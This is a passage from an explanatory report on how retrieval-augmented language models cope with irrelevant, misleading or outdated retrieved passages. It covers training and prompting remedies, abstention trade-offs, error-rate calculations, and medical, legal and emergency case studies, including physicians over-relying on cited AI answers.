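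On five sets of medical questions, the filter trained on general data raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 69.05 to 70.01 percent. Chen and colleagues also replaced a third or two-thirds of the retrieved text with random medical articles, and ReFilter lost less accuracy than the methods they compared it with. But that test gives little evidence of how well ReFilter works with hard negatives or false statements.

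Both methods require access to the model's internal calculations. This gives open-weight models an advantage, since anyone with the skills and hardware can modify them, while users of a proprietary model have to wait for its developer to do so.

### Training on noise

Training on bad passages can also teach a model to handle them. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaMA-2-7B in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. They made four versions of each training question. One had only the gold passage, and the other three each added an off-topic passage, a hard negative or a misleading passage. They made the misleading passage by replacing the answer in a gold passage with a wrong one.

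At each step, the method measures the model's error on all four versions and concentrates on the worst. It minimises

*L*max + 0.1 × (*L*max − *L*min)²

where *L*max and *L*min are the largest and smallest of the four errors. The second term penalises a model that handles one kind of input much better than another. The model also learns to classify the kind of noise in front of it.

| Training of LLaMA-2-7B | Exact match, gold passage only (%) | Exact match, misleading passage added (%) | Drop (points) |
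|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.80 | 38.37 | 13.43 |
| Gold passages only | 74.03 | 65.40 | 8.63 |
| All four versions | 80.17 | 79.23 | 0.94 |
| Adversarial method | 83.07 | 82.10 | 0.97 |

Training on all four versions almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. The adversarial method raised accuracy further but left the drop about the same, so the variety of the examples seems to have reduced the drop more than the focus on the worst example did.

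The trained model kept nearly all of its accuracy, even though a reader with no other knowledge could only guess between the two answers, so it must have used some other clue. It may have learned many of the answers in earlier training, or it may have learned to detect a name that didn't fit the rest of the passage. Fang and colleagues made the test passages in the same way as the training passages, so detecting such names would have helped in their test but might fail on a false page that a person had written from scratch.

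A newer comparison by Lee and colleagues includes harder noise and less encouraging results. They trained three open-weight models on questions with random documents, unrelated chats or hard negatives attached, some of which also came with a useful hint. They compared four methods:

- prompting, with a format meant to help models find evidence in long inputs;
- fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate model answers;
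- an outcome reward, which gives credit for a correct final answer;
- the outcome reward combined with a rationale-aware reward, which gives extra credit when the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning.

The outcome reward also gives credit for correct answers that the model guessed or memorized. The rationale-aware reward addresses this weakness by using a second language model to check whether the marked text matches the useful source.

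With hard negatives, training Qwen3-4B with both rewards raised its harmonic mean over all 11 NoisyBench datasets from 24.6 to 33.4 and its ordinary average from 34.4 to 42.9. The outcome reward alone raised the harmonic mean to 31.5, so it accounts for most of that gain. Prompting raised the harmonic mean only to 25.0, and fine-tuning on examples lowered it to 16.7. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites skills a model already had.

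The gains look different on the three datasets that test answering from documents. The table gives ordinary averages of those scores with hard negatives.

| Model | Untreated | Prompting | Fine-tuning on examples | Outcome reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

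Qwen3-4B gained only about 3 points on these datasets, compared with about 10 on the other eight. Lee and colleagues generated the hard negatives for training with the same procedure they used for NoisyBench, so part of the overall gain may come from the model learning to recognise that style of distractor.

The small DeepSeek model scored higher on documents with the outcome reward alone than with the rationale-aware reward added. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompting did almost as well as training with both rewards, so the claim that prompting fails is too broad, at least for a larger model that answers from documents. Fine-tuning on examples lowered the document scores of all three models.

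(Lee and colleagues also overstate one gain. With random documents, they report that both rewards raised Qwen3-4B's average from 35.7 to 55.5, but the 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.7.)

Much of the loss remains after training. Lee and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B averaged 66.2 on the document datasets with no distractors, more than twice the trained model's score with hard negatives.

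### Telling the model to check

An instruction requires far fewer resources than training and also works with proprietary models. *DRNOISE* tested three instructions with GPT-5.4, which had solved 81 of 100 tasks in the clean condition.

| Instruction added to the question | Correct, noisy condition | False-answer adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0 |
| Check that the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching to confirm it | 28 | 69.1 |
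| Don't trust a summary that states an answer directly; check it against the records | 67 | 19.8 |
| Cite at least two independent records before answering | 64 | 21.0 |

The general instruction recovered 16 of the 69 tasks lost to noise. It probably did not recover more because the false document supports the false answer, so a model that follows the instruction literally can find that support and stop. The instruction also lets the model decide how much searching is enough, and GPT-5.4 tends to stop early once it has a direct answer.

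The more specific instructions recovered most of the loss, which shows that GPT-5.4 could use the records when told to. But both distinguish summaries from records and tell the model which to believe if the two disagree, so *DRNOISE* calls them "attack-aware". Whoever wrote them had to know in advance that the false claim would come in a summary and the truth in the records.

An auditor might reasonably adopt such a rule, but it would be a poor one for Hillford's website, where the correct source is the page that directly states the opening hours and the underlying staff rotas aren't public. An instruction to prefer the council's own pages would work better there, but it wouldn't help if the council had forgotten to remove the 2023 notice.

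### Declining to answer

When the evidence is too poor to support an answer, a system can avoid a mistake by abstaining. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues proposed a way to decide when to abstain. A language model judges whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question, and it was right 93 percent of the time. The system then combines this judgement with the answering model's confidence and declines to answer when the combined score is too low.

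Sufficiency is stricter than relevance. A page about which materials Hillford's recycling centre accepts is relevant to a question about when the centre closes, but it isn't sufficient to answer it. *SURE-RAG* (2026) also counts evidence as insufficient when it supplies only one of two facts an answer needs, or when its passages contradict each other and nothing resolves the conflict.

*S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient to answer a question. The judge accepted only 6.4 percent of inadequate evidence but rejected 31.6 percent of adequate evidence. The system searches again after a rejection, so rejecting adequate evidence mainly slows it down. If it abstained instead, it would withhold an answer to almost a third of the questions for which it had enough evidence.

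How many good answers a system gives up depends on where it sets the threshold. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports accuracy at three settings for a system that scores how safe it is to rely on the evidence. It tested the system on questions designed to expose the effects of biased evidence. Its percentages give these results for 1,000 questions:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Right answers forgone | Wrong answers avoided |
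|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 526 | 474 | – | – |
| 800 | 496 | 304 | 30 | 170 |
| 500 | 390 | 110 | 136 | 364 |

*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) scores a right answer as 1 point, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0. The system scored 52 points when it answered all 1,000 questions, 192 when it answered 800 and 280 when it answered 500. The first 200 abstentions avoided almost six wrong answers for each right answer lost, and the next 300 avoided fewer than two. The benefit depends on how the system ranks questions to decide which to skip. When it ranked them by a standard reranker's confidence, abstaining hardly improved accuracy, because the reranker often assigned high confidence to misleading evidence.

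Better evidence can also reduce errors. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that an organisation can host itself. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the full system answered 63 percent of questions and got 10 percent of those answers wrong. Without the system's tools and checks, the model answered 84 percent and got 52 percent of those wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the full system reduced wrong answers from about 437 to 65 and increased right answers from about 407 to 563. Declining to answer can't add right answers, so much of the improvement must have come from the rest of the system.

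On their own, models abstain too rarely. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 40 combinations of models and reasoning settings. With a single search, the models declined an average of 56.4 percent of the questions they should have declined, up from 17.1 percent without retrieval. Repeated searching lowered the rate to 46.4 percent, consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that o4-mini abstained less reliably when it could search more.

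Models also differ in how often they abstain when given the same option. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) let models skip questions about conflicting personal records. On one set of tests, the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models never skipped a question, and the GPT and Gemini models skipped only about 5 percent. An operator who switches models can't assume that an abstention prompt will still work.

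A strict instruction to answer only from the documents can instead make a model abstain on questions it could answer correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with this instruction and three true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered about 84 percent of the questions correctly without documents. A council that wants to trace every answer to a page might prefer this, but it would make a general-purpose assistant much less useful.

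Faulty labels may distort abstention scores. A benchmark may mark a question as unanswerable because its creators missed an answer that a better search system can find. A model that finds and gives that answer would then lose points for failing to abstain. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which such misses accounted for 50 to 74 percent of the questions marked unanswerable in one dataset.

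Misleading passages are the hardest case because they appear to contain the answer. If the forum post wrongly says that Hillford's recycling centre shuts at 2 pm, a model can confidently repeat the error. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small open-weight models with five passages per question. In one condition the evidence was missing, and in another the researchers had replaced the correct answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which summarises this line of work, explicitly telling a small model to abstain works when evidence is missing but fails when it is misleading.

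Two of the five strategies in that test also had the model answer without documents, so that a disagreement between the two answers could signal a false passage. This can work only if the model has learned something relevant to the question, and it is unlikely to have learned, for example, the Saturday hours of a town recycling centre.

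## What the losses mean where wrong answers do harm

Even a system that filters its search results and sometimes declines to answer will give some wrong answers, and in a hospital or during a flood a wrong answer can lead to a death. A benchmark measures how often a model answers wrongly when given one kind of evidence. To estimate how many wrong answers users will get, an operator also needs to know how often the system retrieves each kind.

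### From benchmark scores to errors per thousand

Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = *p*₁ × *A*₁ + *p*₂ × *A*₂ + …

Each *p* is the share of questions in one evidence condition, such as the search finding the gold passage or returning only false passages. Each *A* is the model's accuracy in that condition. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose 5 percent of searches return only passages with false answers and the rest return clean ones. With the RAGStress scores from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy would be

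0.95 × 100.0 + 0.05 × 29.9 ≈ 96.5 percent

That is about 35 errors per 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.7 percent with clean articles and 74.7 percent with false ones, would make about 16. Based on their scores with clean articles alone, the first model would be expected to make no errors and Claude Opus 4.6 to make 3.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column gives the share of all-false searches at which the model would do equally well with or without documents.

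| Model | Errors per 1,000 if no search is all false | If 2% are | If 5% are | If 20% are | Share at which memory does as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 53 | 84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 11 | 26 | 100 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 15 | 30 | 100 | 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 14 | 35 | 140 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 28 | 50 | 157 | 79 |

The 5 percent is an assumption, and it is the number an operator most needs to measure. RAGStress can't forecast failure rates, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic.

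Even very small shares can change which model is the better choice. By these scores, Qwen3-32B would make fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.6 only if fewer than about 7 searches in 1,000 returned nothing but false passages. (The threshold is rough, because Opus's clean error rate comes from two wrong answers in 700.)

The formula also assumes that the accuracy figures for each evidence condition come from the kinds of questions that face that condition in practice. If Hillford's search fails mostly on unusual questions, and the model is less accurate on those anyway, a benchmark that damages the evidence for a random sample of questions will underestimate the errors.

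### How often medical searches miss the evidence

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For each question, they retrieved 16 passages from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Medical experts then compared every passage with the points that a correct answer must contain.

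For 31 percent of the questions, none of the 16 passages supported even one of those points. The rate was 25 percent for patients' questions and 37 percent for exam-style ones, whose long case histories make poor search queries. Only 22 percent of the passages were relevant, so a typical prompt held three or four relevant passages out of 16.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68 percent without documents to 62 percent with them, a drop of 12 answers out of 200. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 39.5 to 38.5 percent, a drop of 2 answers out of 200. Llama's drop could easily be due to chance, because it is so small and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were factually correct.

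Kim and colleagues traced each statement to the passage the model cited for it, which helps separate errors caused by noise from other errors. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 2.9 percent of its statements were wrong, compared with 4.8 percent when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the error rate rose from 6.2 to 14.5 percent. Some of that increase may come from harder questions, where a search is more likely to fail.

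It is fairer to compare the same required points with and without retrieval. When no retrieved passage supported a point, Llama included it in 51.3 percent of cases without documents and 44.8 percent with them. GPT-4o fell less, from 64.2 to 62.1 percent. Missing evidence can't explain either drop, because the models had no supporting passage in either condition. Both models did better with retrieval when a passage supported the point and the model cited it, but the passages supported only a third of the required points.

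Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. They tested five open-weight models on ten sets of medical questions, retrieving from four collections that ranged from PubMed abstracts to Yahoo Answers. On open-ended questions, retrieval usually changed scores by less than 2 points. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered the average accuracy of all three smaller models with every collection. Nourbakhsh and colleagues say that the two larger models stayed within 1 to 2 points of their scores without retrieval, but Llama-3.1-70B fell from 86.4 to 82.3 percent with one collection of patients' queries and doctors' replies.

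They also tested the effect of noise directly on 100 yes/no/maybe research questions. They chose questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough evidence, then mixed in 20 unrelated documents. The table shows the results with BM25.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy (%) | Relevant documents (%) | With 20 unrelated documents added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
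| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

With the unrelated documents added, all five models scored lower than they did from memory, as they also did with the other three search methods. These losses are severe for off-topic text, which does little harm in most other tests. They are also hard to interpret, because guessing among three answers would score about 33 percent and most of the noisy scores are lower than that. A model that answered "maybe" whenever most of its documents were off topic would produce such scores. That answer would be marked wrong, but a doctor would find it much less dangerous than a confident "yes".

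Findings from other medical studies conflict on whether retrieval helps. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A better embedding model raised its search precision from 27.0 to 39.6 percent, but the answers contained no more of the key facts, and its small language model did best without retrieval. By contrast, *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that retrieval from textbooks significantly improved answers to licensing-exam questions, especially when the system rewrote the query and reranked the results.

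Differences in how often the search finds the evidence, and in whether the model can answer without it, may explain much of the disagreement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a dermatology assistant called CORA with five models. They compared scores only on the questions for which the system classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which was fewer than half. On established exam questions, retrieval added between 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 8.6 points for Gemma 3. On case reports that appeared after the models' training, it added between 3.4 and 22.7 points. These gains show how much good evidence helps, but they don't cover the questions for which the search found too little.

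### Distracting remarks in a patient's history

Noise can also come from the question. Software that drafts clinical notes from a recorded conversation may keep remarks unrelated to the illness. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* by adding one irrelevant sentence to each exam question, such as an aunt's comment about a friend with low blood sugar. One kind of remark lowered accuracy by an average of 10.9 percent for general open-weight models and 3.8 percent for proprietary ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

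*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) tested 28 models on neurosurgery questions that contained irrelevant clinical text and found that accuracy fell by up to 20.4 percent.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) made the remarks more distracting. A language model wrote up to 24 sentences for each question, and the team kept the one that pushed a reference model furthest towards a wrong answer. Nine open-weight models then lost between 19 and 32 points. One sentence, about an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, led Llama-3.1-8B to answer "teardrop cells" instead of "smudge cells". When the model wrote out its reasoning, it labelled the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

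Exam questions probably exaggerate this weakness. Exam writers rarely include a detail for no reason, so a model trained on many of their questions may have learned to treat every detail as a hint. Hong and colleagues also chose the worst remark they could find, while a real patient's small talk will seldom match one of the wrong diagnoses.

How common such remarks are determines whether a defence against them is worthwhile. Hong and colleagues' method blocks the model's attention to the sentence that most affects its answer, if that sentence doesn't fit the rest of the case. It restores accuracy when there is a distracting remark but sometimes removes a real symptom when there isn't. By the formula for overall accuracy, the method helps only if the share of cases with such a remark is above

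cost ÷ (cost + gain)

where the cost is the accuracy lost on clean cases and the gain is the accuracy recovered on distracted ones. For Qwen3-8B, the cost is 1.6 points and the gain 22.8, so the threshold is about 7 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 11 percent. With Vishwanath and colleagues' milder remarks, the gains shrink and the thresholds rise to about 13 and 30 percent. A clinic with tidy notes could therefore make its system less accurate by adding the defence.

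### Commercial tools for legal research

Lawyers have used retrieval-based products for several years, and some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning false statements or claims that the cited source doesn't support. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the vendors' promise in a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

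LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that the study initially compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product limited to how-to guides. The LexisNexis tool answered 65 percent of queries accurately, and the Thomson Reuters tool answered 18 percent accurately. A tool that can't search court decisions will often lack the evidence to answer questions about them, so the gap probably reflects missing evidence as well as system quality.

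The Stanford team then added Thomson Reuters' main research tool to its study. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), that tool hallucinated at twice the rate of the LexisNexis tool.

The range of 17 to 33 percent covers hallucinations from every cause, so it doesn't isolate the effect of noise. A tool may find the right case and misread it, or find an overruled case and treat it as current law. Only the second error comes from retrieval noise. The rates are also for products from 2024. The legal research site beSpacific, in *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, advises caution in citing them in 2026, but it describes an April 2026 ruling in which a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. One brief is enough to show that such errors still reach the courts, but not to estimate how often.

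### Whether a reviewer catches a wrong answer with a citation

Hospitals and law firms usually require a person to check the system's answer. Citations are meant to make this easier by letting the reviewer read the source. But a misleading passage does support the wrong answer, and a passage that is only on the right subject may seem to.

Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, which used the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones abandoned.

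The benefit came entirely from the questions that CORA got right. From the published counts, CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians gave the right final answer a third of the time, less often than before they saw its answer. None of the 44 who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one.

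Citations seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians accepted CORA's wrong answers. In 48 cases, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they judged at least one citation supportive, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no support.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their answers may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, and it hid the source names that doctors would normally use to judge the sources. The physicians were answering exam questions, not treating patients.

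The formula for overall accuracy also applies to a person working with a system. CORA's help raised physicians' accuracy by about 16 points when CORA was right and lowered it by about 18 when CORA was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, physicians would be more accurate without CORA only if it was wrong on more than about 47 percent of questions, which is a strong argument for using it. But physicians who switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one made an error they wouldn't have made alone, and a hospital may regard such errors as worse than the ones it failed to prevent.

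Studies of other kinds of advice also find that people give up correct judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images with help from an AI system. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger, which matters for emergency work. Chanda and colleagues' study had a rate of 17 in 736, or about 2 percent, by the same measure, though both rates also depend on how often each system was wrong.

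Explaining biased AI advice may not stop it from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

### Two arguments about emergencies

For emergency response, the same results support opposite policies. Those in favour of using retrieval now can point out that every model did better on DisastQA's multiple-choice questions with noisy documents than from memory. An agency that relied on a model's memory until retrieval was flawless would give more wrong answers in the meantime, and some of those could also lead to deaths.

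Opponents can reply that an average doesn't show when the errors happen. Chen and colleagues describe disaster information as scattered across official bulletins, scientific reports and social media, and as often incomplete or contradictory. If false reports multiply while an event is changing quickly, wrong answers will cluster in the hours when people most depend on the answers. DisastQA can't show whether this happens, because it contains no planted falsehoods.

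Suppose Hillford's chatbot runs on Qwen3-32B and receives 2 percent of its yearly questions during a flood. During the flood, 40 percent of searches return only false or outdated passages, and no searches do so during the rest of the year. Based on the RAGStress scores, the chatbot would be 99.4 percent accurate over the year but 72 percent accurate during the flood, well below the 83 percent that the model scored from memory. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why an operator should calculate accuracy separately for emergencies.

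The errors would also repeat. If an outdated page lists the bridge as open, everyone who asks may get the same wrong answer, and many may drive towards the bridge.

Memory is the wrong comparison for some of these questions, though. No model learned in training which roads are under water this morning, so the alternative is abstention, with a referral to an emergency line. Suppose a wrong answer does *h* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstention does neither. Answering is then worthwhile only if accuracy is above

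*h* ÷ (1 + *h*)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is 80 percent accuracy, and a chatbot that is right 72 percent of the time should abstain. If nobody answers the emergency line, abstaining also does harm, and the threshold falls.

Both arguments can therefore be right about different questions. The way to make flood water safe to drink doesn't change from hour to hour, and many sources agree on it, so noisy retrieval is probably much better than nothing. Which bridge is open changes quickly, and the correct answer may be on only one page. An agency could let its chatbot answer the first kind of question from a broad collection and the second only from one official list that somebody keeps up to date.

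### What an operator can test before use

An operator can measure most of the formula's inputs. Hillford's council could run its own search on a sample of real questions and have staff record whether each search returned the right page, the right page alongside a false or outdated one, only false pages, or nothing useful. Kim and colleagues similarly had experts label passages for 200 questions.

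Measuring rare conditions takes larger samples. If 5 percent of searches return only false pages, the council needs about 450 questions to measure that share to within 2 points. If it checks 300 questions and finds no such case, the true share could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean about 7 errors per 1,000 questions for a model with Qwen3-32B's scores.

The council would then test the whole system in each condition, using the same questions. It could remove the page about the recycling centre, replace it with the 2023 notice, or leave it and add the forum post. For each version, staff should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They would need to repeat the test after changing the model, the search or the collection, and estimate separate shares for busy periods such as floods.

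If a person checks the system's answers, the test should include that person. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where the reviewer and the system disagree, especially when the system is wrong. A hospital could include some wrong answers with plausible citations in a training exercise and count how many its doctors catch. Chanda and colleagues also suggest trying designs that warn the reader when the search has found little, or that distinguish a source that proves the answer from one merely on the same subject.

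Some official rules now require checks on what these systems produce. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate. This should catch invented cases. But the requirement applies to the finished filing, and doesn't extend to testing the research tool with outdated or conflicting sources. A lawyer could also confirm that a case exists and cite it correctly without noticing that a later court has overruled it.
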